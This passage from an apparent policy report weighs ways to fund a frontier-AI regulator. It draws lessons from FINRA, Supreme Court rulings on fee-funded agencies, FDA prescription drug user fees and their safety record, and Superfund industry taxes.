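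FINRA avoids the first of these problems. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it, and it charges them fees under rules it files with the SEC, which can suspend a change. It has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body would have perhaps five or ten.

Other developers' positions are less specific about money. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's recommendations, but this does not commit them to funding the plan. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. That comparison does not settle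 who would pay, because the FAA gets most of its money from taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel, so passengers and airlines pay much more towards it than aircraft manufacturers do.

The Trump administration has considered a similar plan. The Bloomberg story reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC and give Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, a larger role in setting standards. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* later reported that a draft order for a self-regulatory body had circulated inside the administration before work on it stalled. Hassabis had hoped the body would be running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global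 AI watchdog* (2026).

Industry funding attracts less criticism than industry control, although the two are hard to separate in a self-regulatory body. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that such bodies can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A compulsory levy paid to a government agency would raise the same money without giving the companies seats on the board.

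### What the Supreme Court allows

Two recent Supreme Court rulings make it easier for Congress to fund an AI regulator from fees. The first concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which draws its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap, without asking Congress each year. Lenders' trade groups argued that this violated the Constitution's appropriations rule, but the Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending it for stated purposes, so it does not have to be annual.

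The June draft's fee account would easily pass that test, because the draft names the source, the account and the purposes. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, a federal law, requires officials to pay the money they collect into the Treasury unless another law lets them keep it. The FRONTIER Act does not give that permission, unless a court reads the word "offset" as doing so. As written, its fee would probably repay the Treasury for the cost of registration, and the Under Secretary would still need Congress to provide a budget.

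The second ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned how much discretion Congress can give an agency over the size of a charge. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate but told the FCC to collect enough for those purposes, and the FCC adjusts the charge every three months. A conservative nonprofit argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, interpreted the requirement of "sufficient" funding as a maximum as well as a minimum, so the FCC may not raise more than the programmes need.

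The FRONTIER Act uses the same word for a much narrower purpose, so its fee should survive a challenge. The June draft explicitly bans charging more than cost, which should protect it too, although its long list of recoverable activities would give a challenger more to argue about. Both let the regulator decide the fee base. Congress gave the FCC a little more guidance by requiring contributions to be equitable and non-discriminatory, and adding that phrase to an AI bill would be a simple precaution. These limits apply to Congress, so New York's levy has to satisfy the state's own constitution.

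The FCC ruling also bears on the FINRA model, because a private company calculates the FCC's charge. The Court accepted this because the FCC makes the final decision. An AI standards body would be harder to defend in court if it could set its own fees without a government agency able to overrule it, or if it could block a model by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In the abstract of a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

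The CFPB's budget remained vulnerable after the bureau won in court. In 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter, and Congress later cut the cap on its funding by almost half. The June draft has the same weakness, because a director who did not want to charge developers could leave the fee at zero. The FRONTIER Act's mandatory fee would be harder to ignore, but it would raise only enough to keep a register.

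## Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration

Drug companies have paid towards the review of their own products since 1993, and researchers have probably studied their fees more closely than any other charge of this type. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) $1.458 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. These fees were more than fourteen times the yearly budget that the June draft of the federal AI bill authorised, and they covered 77% of the cost of reviewing prescription drugs.

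### Why the industry agreed to pay

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 because drug reviews took too long. In the late 1980s the median wait from application to decision was 29 months, according to *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008), a history by the Congressional Research Service. The FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million. The delays also harmed patients, and AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters by lying down and pretending to be dead.

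The FDA said it had too few reviewers, but the agency's own account, Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, acknowledges that this was only part of the problem. An application could sit untouched while one group of reviewers waited for another. Companies also submitted unfinished applications, with blank pages for the results of ongoing studies, because they knew nobody would read them for months.

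The FDA had resisted charging companies since the 1950s. In a 1983 study, its officials predicted that fees would make the agency dependent on the income and give companies more influence over reviews. They also worried that the public would suspect a conflict of interest behind any controversial decision.

Companies had a different objection, that they would pay more and get nothing for it. From 1985 the White House regularly proposed fees that would replace part of the FDA's appropriation and so reduce the federal deficit. Congress refused each year and restored the money, sometimes so late that the agency warned its staff of possible layoffs.

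Gerald Mossinghoff, the head of the manufacturers' trade association, broke the deadlock. He had come from the Patent Office, which was funded entirely by application fees. His association set four conditions: the fees had to come on top of existing appropriations, pay only for drug reviews, be reasonable, and be part of a long-term commitment to improve the process. The first application fee was about $100,000, so finishing a review one month sooner would repay it a hundred times over.

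The drug industry agreed to the fees because it could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. AI developers have no similar reason to accept New York's levy, since the state does not approve models before release. They would more readily accept a fee for a federal evaluator that could delay a release, but they would expect quick reviews in return.

### Two fees and a yearly sum

Companies now pay two fees. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, an application that includes clinical data (results from trials in people) costs $4,600,753, and one without it costs half as much, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. A company also pays a programme fee of $416,857 a year for each prescription drug it markets, up to five products per approved application. The application fee is a user fee in the strict sense, while the programme fee is closer to an assessment.

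In fiscal 2025, 43% of applications were exempt from the fee or had it waived. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt, and a small business can get the fee waived on its first application.

The FDA starts with the total it wants to raise and works back to the individual fees. The law sets a base amount and a list of adjustments. The figures for fiscal 2026 come from FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*:

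| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Base carried over from the previous year | 1,434.38 |
| Inflation, at 5.03% | 72.17 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | 4.00 |
| New posts promised in the last renewal | 4.86 |
| Other direct costs of promised projects | 40.63 |
| Total to collect | 1,556.04 |

Application fees must bring in 20% of the total, and programme fees the other 80%. The FDA expected the equivalent of about 66 full-price applications, so it divided $311 million by that number to get a fee of $4.68 million per application. It divided the remaining $1.245 billion among about 2,815 products to get a fee of $442,213 per product. In some years it adds an amount for a heavier workload.

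Congress moved to the 80/20 split between programme and application fees in 2017 because the number of applications is unpredictable. The equivalent of 81 full applications paid fees in fiscal 2019, but only 45 did in 2022. In 2024, application fees fell 25% short of the forecast, but programme fees exceeded their forecast by 6%, and the total missed its target by only 0.1%. Revenue from a charge per model evaluation would be unpredictable in the same way as revenue from application fees.

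The programme fee is charged per product, so a company pays the same for a drug with $10 billion in annual sales as for one with $10 million. This makes the fee easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it favours companies with a few very profitable drugs. Charging for each listed product also changed how companies behaved and, according to Woodcock and Junod, finally allowed the agency to clear out-of-date entries from its records.

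### A floor that rises only with prices

Congress promised the industry that fees would supplement appropriations and not replace them. To enforce the promise, the law sets three conditions that the FDA must meet every year before it can collect and spend the money:

- Its total appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least the 1997 amount, adjusted for inflation.
- An appropriations act must specify how much it may collect in fees.
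- It must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

In fiscal 2025 the floor for drug reviews was $288 million and the FDA spent $399 million, so Congress could have cut $111 million without breaking the rule. The floor is the 1997 spending level adjusted for inflation, but the work has grown enormously since then, so fees have paid for almost all the growth. Fees covered 7% of the programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

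Staffing followed the same pattern. Between 1992 and 2007, the number of posts in the human drug programme funded by appropriations fell from 2,390 to 1,772. Fees funded 1,143 posts by 2007, so the total still rose. No one can know what Congress would have appropriated without the fees, but the promise that fees would supplement appropriations did not stop the taxpayer's share from shrinking.

The floor on drug-review spending may also force the FDA to cut other activities when Congress does not cover inflation and pay rises, as the agency's five-year plan acknowledges. The FDA puts drug reviews first because missing the floor would cost it more than a billion dollars in fees. Critics have complained since the 1990s that this leaves less money for work that fees do not support.

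The condition about appropriations acts shows that a fee can bring an agency little independence. In seven of the years from 1998 to 2009, the FDA collected more in fees than the acts specified. It still holds $78.9 million of the excess, which it cannot spend. Congress has since changed the acts' standard wording so that the agency can use any later excess.

### A new bargain every five years

The FDA's authority to charge the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry's trade associations negotiate performance goals, which the agency sets out in a commitment letter. Most of the goals are deadlines. The original agreement gave the agency until 1997 to finish nine in ten reviews on time. That meant six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment, and a year for standard ones.

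The FDA can meet the deadline without approving the drug, because a letter listing an application's deficiencies counts as a decision. The agency also bargained shrewdly at the start. Nobody had asked how well it was already performing, so its goal for the first year was one it had met the year before.

The letters have since come to cover much more than deadlines. The one for 2023 to 2027 ran to 71 pages, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments*. In it, the FDA promised 352 new posts, along with projects on rare diseases, manufacturing and drug safety. In each previous renewal, Congress generally accepted what the FDA and the industry had agreed.

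The FDA's current authority to collect the fees ends on September 30, 2027. Talks on the next five years began with a public meeting in July 2025. Around that time Marty Makary, who led the agency, suggested lower fees, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. The negotiators finished the technical discussions in May 2026, and American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* summarises the last set of minutes. The FDA published a draft letter on August 14 and took comments until October 16.

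*Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reports that the new fee agreement is the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it and to include less hiring. The negotiators also discussed "America First" fee incentives, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Al-Faruque, 2026), so a renewal can pick up political aims that have little to do with paying for reviews. The health secretary has to send the final agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027. In November a senior FDA official predicted that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

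### How much faster reviews became

Reviews became much faster after 1992. The figures below, from the Congressional Research Service and, for 2026, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), are median months from submission to approval:

| Year | Priority drugs | Standard drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| 1997 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
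| 2002 | 19.1 | 15.3 |
| 2006 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| 2026 | 8 | 12 |

The jump in 2002 came when the agency had more work than its resources could handle. The rise from six to eight months for priority drugs since 2006 mostly reflects a 2012 change in how the deadline is counted. For most novel drugs, it now runs from the date the FDA accepts an application for review, about 60 days after the application arrives.

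The Chamber, which supports renewal, adds that 70% of new medicines reached patients abroad first in 1992, while about 70% now win their first approval in the United States. The fees can't explain all of that change, since where a company files first also depends on prices and on how other countries' regulators perform.

Drug reviews may have sped up after the 1992 fee law because the agency had more money, whatever its source. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry Funding of the FDA*, allowed for the trend before 1992 and still credited the law with much of the fall in approval times. In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues (2003) compared funding sources and found that more staff led to faster reviews, and that it mattered little whether fees or appropriations paid the salaries. If Carpenter's team is right, Congress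 could have achieved the same speed with tax money. The strongest argument for the fees is that Congress had declined for years to provide that money.

Companies also now submit more complete applications, which need fewer resubmissions. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to use fees to pay for meetings with them while trials are still in progress. A company loses a quarter of its fee if the agency refuses to accept its application, which penalizes incomplete submissions.

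### Whether speed cost lives

The best-known evidence of harm is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They showed that once the law was in force, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and 3.3 times the odds of the maker discontinuing a version of the drug.

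These estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA challenged the data within months. Clark Nardinelli and two agency colleagues wrote to the journal that they could not reproduce the result with the agency's own records, and that the researchers had placed some drugs on the wrong side of the deadline. The journal published a correction along with the exchange. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and a different team, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline.

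A later study by a separate group is more persuasive. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or a public safety alert. After adjustment for the type of drug and other factors, drugs approved close to the deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had them at about half the rate of drugs with longer reviews. Speed by itself was therefore not the problem among these drugs, probably because the quickest reviews tend to be of drugs with the clearest evidence.

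Because none of these studies assigned deadlines at random, the deadlines may not have caused the pattern. A drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to assess, so it is more likely to reach the final weeks before the deadline, and the same side effect may cause trouble later. The statistical adjustments help only if they account for what made the drug hard to assess.

Studies of review speed in general have reached different conclusions about safety. Mary Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, used reports of adverse reactions and found that drugs with faster reviews later had more serious reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used the same kind of reports and found no such link. Doctors and patients send in most of these reports voluntarily,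 so the totals depend on how widely people use a drug and how much publicity it gets. Researchers have to adjust for both, and different adjustments can produce different results.

Studies of drug withdrawals found no clear loss of safety. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, calculated in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the drugs approved in the years before the law and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Berndt and his colleagues found no significant change either. With so few withdrawals, however, these comparisons could detect only a large effect.

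In *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals*, Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law that introduced the fees. About 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the law received a black-box warning or left the market within 16 years, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it. Part of the increase may have come from the agency looking harder for side effects, which would also lead to more warnings.

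In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to weigh the gains against the harm. They estimated that earlier sales gave companies $7 billion to $11 billion, and that earlier access was worth $7 billion to $20 billion to patients. At $100,000 per year of life, the combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme-case estimate of the harm, based on drugs that companies submitted in the law's first decade and later withdrew for safety reasons, was 56,000 life-years lost. The lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times that.

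The result is fairly strong evidence that faster reviews were worth having. But the estimate counts harm only from drugs that companies withdrew, so it misses reactions to drugs that stayed on the market. The gain comes from faster reviews, which appropriations could also have funded, so the estimate does not show whether companies should be the ones to pay.

### The ban on paying for safety monitoring

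For the law's first ten years, the FDA could not use fees to monitor drugs after approving them, because the industry had agreed to pay on the condition that the money fund only reviews. The agency hired reviewers with fees, while the staff who tracked side effects depended on appropriations, which barely kept up with inflation. The FDA was approving drugs faster, but its ability to spot mistakes did not grow to match.

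In 2002, Congress loosened the rule to let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs for up to three years after approval, though only drugs approved from October of that year. This allowed the FDA to double the number of staff who watched for side effects. In 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The new money could not have paid for monitoring Vioxx, which had been on sale since 1999.

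In 2007 Congress removed the time limit and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years. Fees can now pay for collecting reports of side effects, building databases to analyse them, and enforcing orders for further studies. They still cannot pay for most routine inspections or for reviewing advertisements for drugs already on the market.

In 2008, fees still supplied more of the FDA's budget for work before a drug's approval (58%) than for work after it (25%). New York's AI levy should avoid this mistake by also covering the review of incident reports.

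### Money, goals and deadlines

Drug companies' fees could give the industry influence over the FDA in three separate ways, and the evidence for them differs a great deal. Critics of the fees often treat the three as one problem.

#### Dependence on the money

The FDA depends on the fees. When the fee law was close to expiring in past years, the agency prepared layoff notices for reviewers, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) by the biotechnology trade group BIO. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reported that after Congress renewed the law in 2022, on the day it was due to expire, the agency pleaded with companies to pay quickly and had received most of the money by November 10.

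There is much less evidence that the fees make the FDA lenient towards the companies that pay them. In several respects the fee system is better designed than its reputation suggests. Companies cannot lawfully refuse to pay, and the FDA keeps the fee when it rejects a drug. It also pools the money. Approving more drugs does not increase the total the agency aims to collect, because the law fixes that total first. An extra product on the market lowers every company's programme fee.

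In a 2002 government survey of FDA scientists, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. The survey does not show that the pressure came from fees, and managers can also push for approvals in an agency that taxpayers fund.

The FDA's dependence on drug companies' fees gives the companies leverage when the fees are up for renewal, because the agency needs a deal before the money stops. Bank supervisors also depend on money from the industry they oversee, but most do not have to renegotiate it every five years.

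#### Negotiated goals

Drug companies have influence over how the FDA spends their fees. In 1992, they made their support for the fees conditional on how the agency could spend the money, and for ten years the law barred the FDA from spending it on safety monitoring. Industry representatives still negotiate finances with the agency. In one recent session, according to FDA minutes, they accepted its cost estimates for outside assessments and asked for more detail on its payroll.

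Patient and consumer groups have a weaker position than the industry. Congress has required the FDA to consult them since 2007, but they meet the agency separately from the industry. On April 20, 2026, FDA officials gave consumer advocates an overview of the agreement they had already worked out with the industry (FDA, 2026). The advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

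Through the fees, companies influence what the agency works on and how fast, but they do not buy decisions on particular drugs. Many patients also want fast reviews. Still, it is easy to measure whether the agency finishes reviews on time, and it has no equivalent goal for getting decisions right. An agency that reports on its timeliness every year to the companies that pay it will tend to organise itself around meeting deadlines.

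#### Deadlines

The statistical evidence is strongest here, because two separate groups found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline. But a deadline can have this effect whoever funds the regulator. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, when no formal deadline applied. Drugs approved in those surges later had more serious side effects, including deaths. The researchers attributed the surges to officials trying to finish outstanding work.

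A legislature could therefore keep the fee and drop the negotiation, as New York has done, or keep the deadline but let reviewers extend it in difficult cases. *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that the draft letter for 2028 to 2032 includes a discretionary one-time extension of the deadline. That is a sensible response to the evidence, provided that managers do not treat each extension as a failure. The same point applies to proposals to copy drug fees for AI evaluators, especially any that let a developer release its model when time runs out, because a drug company must still wait if the deadline passes without a decision.

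### What fees protected in 2025

The scheme faced its hardest test so far in 2025, when the Trump administration froze hiring in January and dismissed hundreds of FDA employees in February. Those dismissed included medical device reviewers whose salaries came largely from a similar fee. The administration called many of them back within days, after the device industry objected. In April it began laying off about 3,500 people at the agency. Officials said the layoffs would spare reviewers, but many of the policy and administrative staff who supported reviewers lost their jobs.

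The effects on drug reviews were uneven. In June the FDA told KalVista, a small company with a drug for a rare swelling disorder, that it would miss the review deadline because of its heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug a few weeks late. According to the agency's accounts, staff time on drug reviews rose by 3% in fiscal 2025, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time workers. That figure overstates the work done, since it counts approved leave as hours worked and many of the people laid off in April stayed on the payroll for months.

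The FDA had planned to fill 82 of the posts promised in the last renewal that year, but it filled 24 because the government had decided not to hire the rest. Companies still paid their fees in full. The agency's fee income rose by 6% while its spending of fee money fell slightly, and the unspent balance grew from $297 million to $414 million. The agency expected to spend 6% less on fee-funded salaries in 2026.

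The law caps the reserve at 14 weeks of operating costs. Early in 2026, the FDA forecast that the reserve would exceed the cap by about $94 million, and it expected to cut the next year's fees in response. For fiscal 2027, the application fee fell by 2% and the product fee by 6%, which returned some of the money to the companies.

Most of the US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not passed appropriations. The FDA began those 43 days with about eleven and a half weeks of fee money in reserve, so its staff could continue reviewing applications that companies had already paid for. But it could not collect new fees, because an appropriations act has to authorise them each year. A company that finished a fee-paying application in the first week of October could not submit it until the middle of November, even if it had the $4.7 million fee ready.

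## Taxes and fees for cleaning up toxic and nuclear waste

Congress has renewed the drug fees every time they came close to expiring, but it let the taxes that paid to clean up the country's worst toxic waste sites lapse for more than 26 years. The fee meant to pay for a permanent nuclear waste store brought in billions of dollars more than the government spent, and the store has not been built. Neither charge funded a regulator, but auditors have followed both for decades, so they are good evidence of how a levy can fail after a legislature passes it.

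### Three taxes and a trust fund

The 1980 law usually called Superfund gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) two ways to pay for a cleanup. EPA can make the responsible parties pay, including a site's past and present owners and the companies that sent or carried waste there. If those parties are gone or cannot afford the cleanup, EPA can use a trust fund, which Congress filled mainly by taxing industry.

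The first taxes fell on crude oil, imported petroleum products and 42 basic chemicals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021), Congress chose those 42 because manufacturers make many other chemicals from them, so it could tax a large industry at a few points. In 1986 it added taxes on imported products made from those chemicals and on corporate income. The corporate tax applied to any company above an income threshold, including companies that had never handled a hazardous substance. For example, a bank with $100 million of taxable income would have paid $117,600.

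| Tax | Rate in 1995 | Rate since reinstatement | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil and imported petroleum products | 9.7 cents a barrel | 16.4 cents a barrel in 2023, then rising with inflation | No expiry date |
| Basic chemicals and imported products made from them | $0.22 to $4.87 a ton | $0.44 to $9.74 a ton | End of 2031 |
| Corporate income above $2 million | 0.12% | Not reinstated | Repealed in 2014 |

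Consumer prices nearly doubled between 1995 and 2022, so the new chemical rates are worth about the same as the old ones, and the new oil rate started out slightly lower in real terms.

The oil tax also caused a trade dispute. The 1986 law charged 11.7 cents a barrel on imported oil and 8.2 cents on American crude. Canada, Mexico and the European Community complained, an international trade panel ruled against the United States, and Congress set both rates at 9.7 cents. An AI levy that charged foreign developers more could draw a similar complaint.

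By the mid-1990s the three taxes raised about $1.5 billion a year, and in 1996 the trust fund had almost $4 billion unspent.

### Twenty-six years without the taxes

The taxes expired on December 31, 1995. Republicans had won control of Congress a year earlier, and many of them wanted to change the rules on liability for old waste before renewing the taxes. Congress never agreed on those changes. Members introduced bills to restore the taxes in every later Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service, but none passed until 2021.

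The tax lapse was easy to ignore at first because the fund had enough money that no cleanup had to stop in 1996. EPA kept spending the old tax money until the end of fiscal 2003. After that, general taxpayers provided most of the budget, which was about $1.2 billion a year by the late 2010s.

A similar fund for oil spills went through the same cycle. Its tax expired in 1994 and returned in 2006, when the fund had fallen to $485 million. By the end of fiscal 2024 it held $9.6 billion, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* notes that some may see a balance of that size as a reason not to extend the tax beyond 2025.

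Congress has renewed drug fees six times, probably because companies need the FDA's approval and so lobby for renewal. Oil refiners got no such benefit from the Superfund tax, and after it expired in 1995 their lobbyists only had to block its renewal. AI developers would have little more reason than refiners did to support renewing the three-year fee in the June draft of the federal AI bill, unless they needed something from CAISI, such as permission to release a model.

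### How far missing money explains slower cleanups

Cleanups did slow down. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor is now called, examined the years from 1999 to 2013 in GAO's *Trends in Federal Funding and Cleanup of EPA's Nonfederal National Priorities List* (2015). The National Priorities List is EPA's register of the most seriously contaminated sites, and GAO looked at the roughly 1,100 on it that the federal government does not own. About 39 million people lived within three miles of one in 2013. Over the 15 years, in constant 2013 dollars:

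- Yearly appropriations for Superfund fell from about $2 billion to $1.1 billion, or 45%.
- The number of cleanup projects finished each year fell by 37%.
- The number of sites each year where all construction was complete fell by 84%.

The best evidence that funding affected Superfund cleanups comes from an unexpected increase in 2009. EPA pays for work in progress before it starts anything new, so budget cuts first delay projects that are ready to begin. About a third of new projects did not get funding in the year they were ready. In 2009 the economic stimulus act gave Superfund an extra $639 million, and EPA started every project that was ready in 2009 and 2010. Completions then rose from 47 in 2010 to 87 in 2012. By 2012 the extra money had run out, and EPA funded none of the 21 projects that were ready that year.

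Waiting also made some projects more expensive. Contamination can spread through groundwater while a site sits idle, and EPA then has to survey it again and redesign the cleanup.

Lower funding cannot explain the whole decline. As EPA finished the easier sites, harder ones made up more of the list. The list had 10 mining sites in 1999 and 44 in 2013. Mining sites are by far the most expensive type, typically costing about $750,000 each per year, compared with $14,000 for a landfill or other waste facility. EPA officials also blamed a shortage of staff in the regional offices. GAO's counts include sites that polluters cleaned up at their own expense, and a cut in EPA's budget would affect those much less. The 84% figure is probably the worst guide to the effect of funding, because a site counts as complete only when its last and hardest project is done.

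The cuts are even harder to blame on the lapse of the taxes. EPA officials dated the first big drop in appropriations to fiscal 2000, when the fund still had tax money in it. Congress could have spent that money faster or later made up the difference from general revenue, but it chose not to. Inflation also accounted for much of the decline, since appropriations fell by only 26% before adjusting for prices. The lapse did remove a source of income that Congress had reserved for cleanups. Superfund then had to compete each year with everything else in the budget, and it gradually lost funding.

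The decline continued after GAO's study. Public Interest Network (2022), a group that campaigned for the taxes, counted 91 cleanup projects started in 1999 and 14 in 2021. It counted another 37 that could not start that year for lack of money. EPA cleared that backlog only when the 2021 infrastructure law gave it a one-off $3.5 billion.

### What the reinstated taxes have raised

The infrastructure law also brought back the chemical taxes from July 2022, and the Inflation Reduction Act restored the oil tax from January 2023. Neither has raised what the government expected. Bogardus and Borst (2024), in *Superfund tax shortfall*, compared the forecast of the tax money EPA would have for fiscal 2024 with the amounts that had come in:

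| Tax | Forecast | Received | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and petroleum products | $858 million | $732 million | 85% |
| Chemicals | Almost $1.7 billion | $473 million | 28% |
| Total | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | 48% |

Gómez (2025) gave a higher total of $1.44 billion in *Many Factors Can Affect Cleanup of Sites Across the U.S.*, a GAO statement to the Senate. The totals probably differ because the Treasury had not yet certified all the receipts when the journalists were writing. The higher total was still 58% of the forecast.

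Receipts have since improved. OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* lists four quarterly amounts for fiscal 2025 that total $1.607 billion. Some of the increase must come from the oil tax, which applied for only nine months of fiscal 2023. But the original ten-year estimates for the two taxes imply about $2.5 billion a year, so the taxes still bring in about a third less than Congress expected.

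The oil tax came close to its forecast because barrels are easy to count. The chemical tax is much harder to apply to imports. An imported product is taxable if the 42 chemicals make up more than 20% of its weight or value, down from 50%, and the importer has to work out what went into it. Trade groups told Bogardus and Borst that their members were struggling with rules the tax authorities had not finished writing. A representative of one group suggested that importers might have dropped some products to avoid the trouble, but she had not heard of any member doing so. A Treasury spokesperson said that such gaps are not unusual for new taxes. For an AI levy, the risk would be greatest if the fee were based on something nobody has measured before, such as a company's revenue from frontier models alone.

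Congress also used the new taxes to replace some of Superfund's general funding. The regular Superfund appropriation was $537 million in fiscal 2024. Congress cut it by 47% to $283 million for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations*, and EPA (2026) asked for only $290 million for 2027. With $1.6 billion in tax receipts, Superfund has about $1.9 billion for 2026, compared with about $1.2 billion a year before the taxes returned. Its budget has therefore grown by only about $700 million, and more than half of the tax money has replaced general revenue. Superfund has no minimum taxpayer share like the one the drug-fee law sets to limit this.

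Supporters wanted the taxes largely so that polluting industries would pay instead of the public. But because the taxes replaced public money, a shortfall in them now leaves less for cleanups. The chemical tax expires again at the end of 2031. Opponents also want to end the oil tax before then, and Congress.wiki's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* (2026) lists a repeal bill that Representative Mike Carey, an Ohio Republican, introduced in February.

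### Polluters and payers

The Superfund taxes fall on raw materials, whatever happens to the waste, so supporters' description of them as a way to make polluters pay is only loosely true. If two factories each use 10,000 tons of a chemical taxed at $9.74 a ton, the tax is $97,400 for each, even if one recycles all its waste and the other leaks it into a river. A factory can lower its bill only by using less of the chemical, so in the terms used earlier for incentive charges, the rate per unit of harm is zero.

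Companies' incentive to be careful came from the liability rules, which work separately from the taxes. Courts have held companies responsible even for dumping that was legal at the time, and often for the whole cost of cleaning up a site that several companies used. This gives every company today a reason to watch where its waste goes, because it may have to pay for the cleanup decades later.

Liability has also paid for much more of the work. Since 1980, EPA has obtained commitments worth $52.5 billion from responsible parties, with $44.2 billion for cleanups and $8.3 billion to repay EPA's own costs, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. At the 2025 rate, the reinstated taxes would take about 33 years to raise as much.

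EPA does much worse when it cleans up first and bills the polluters later. Bureaucracy Times' *EPA Recovered Just 40% of Superfund Cleanup Costs as Oversight Gaps Persisted* (2026) summarises a GAO report from November, which found that EPA had recovered $7.7 billion of the $19.2 billion it spent at 1,622 sites between 1996 and 2024. At a former wood-treatment plant in Georgia, EPA spent over $60 million and recovered $556,004. EPA could not have collected all the remaining $11.5 billion, because some companies no longer exist or have good legal defences. But it still has no measure of how much it could have collected, 18 years after its inspector general recommended one. Many of the specialists who traced old polluters have also left, and EPA did not replace them.

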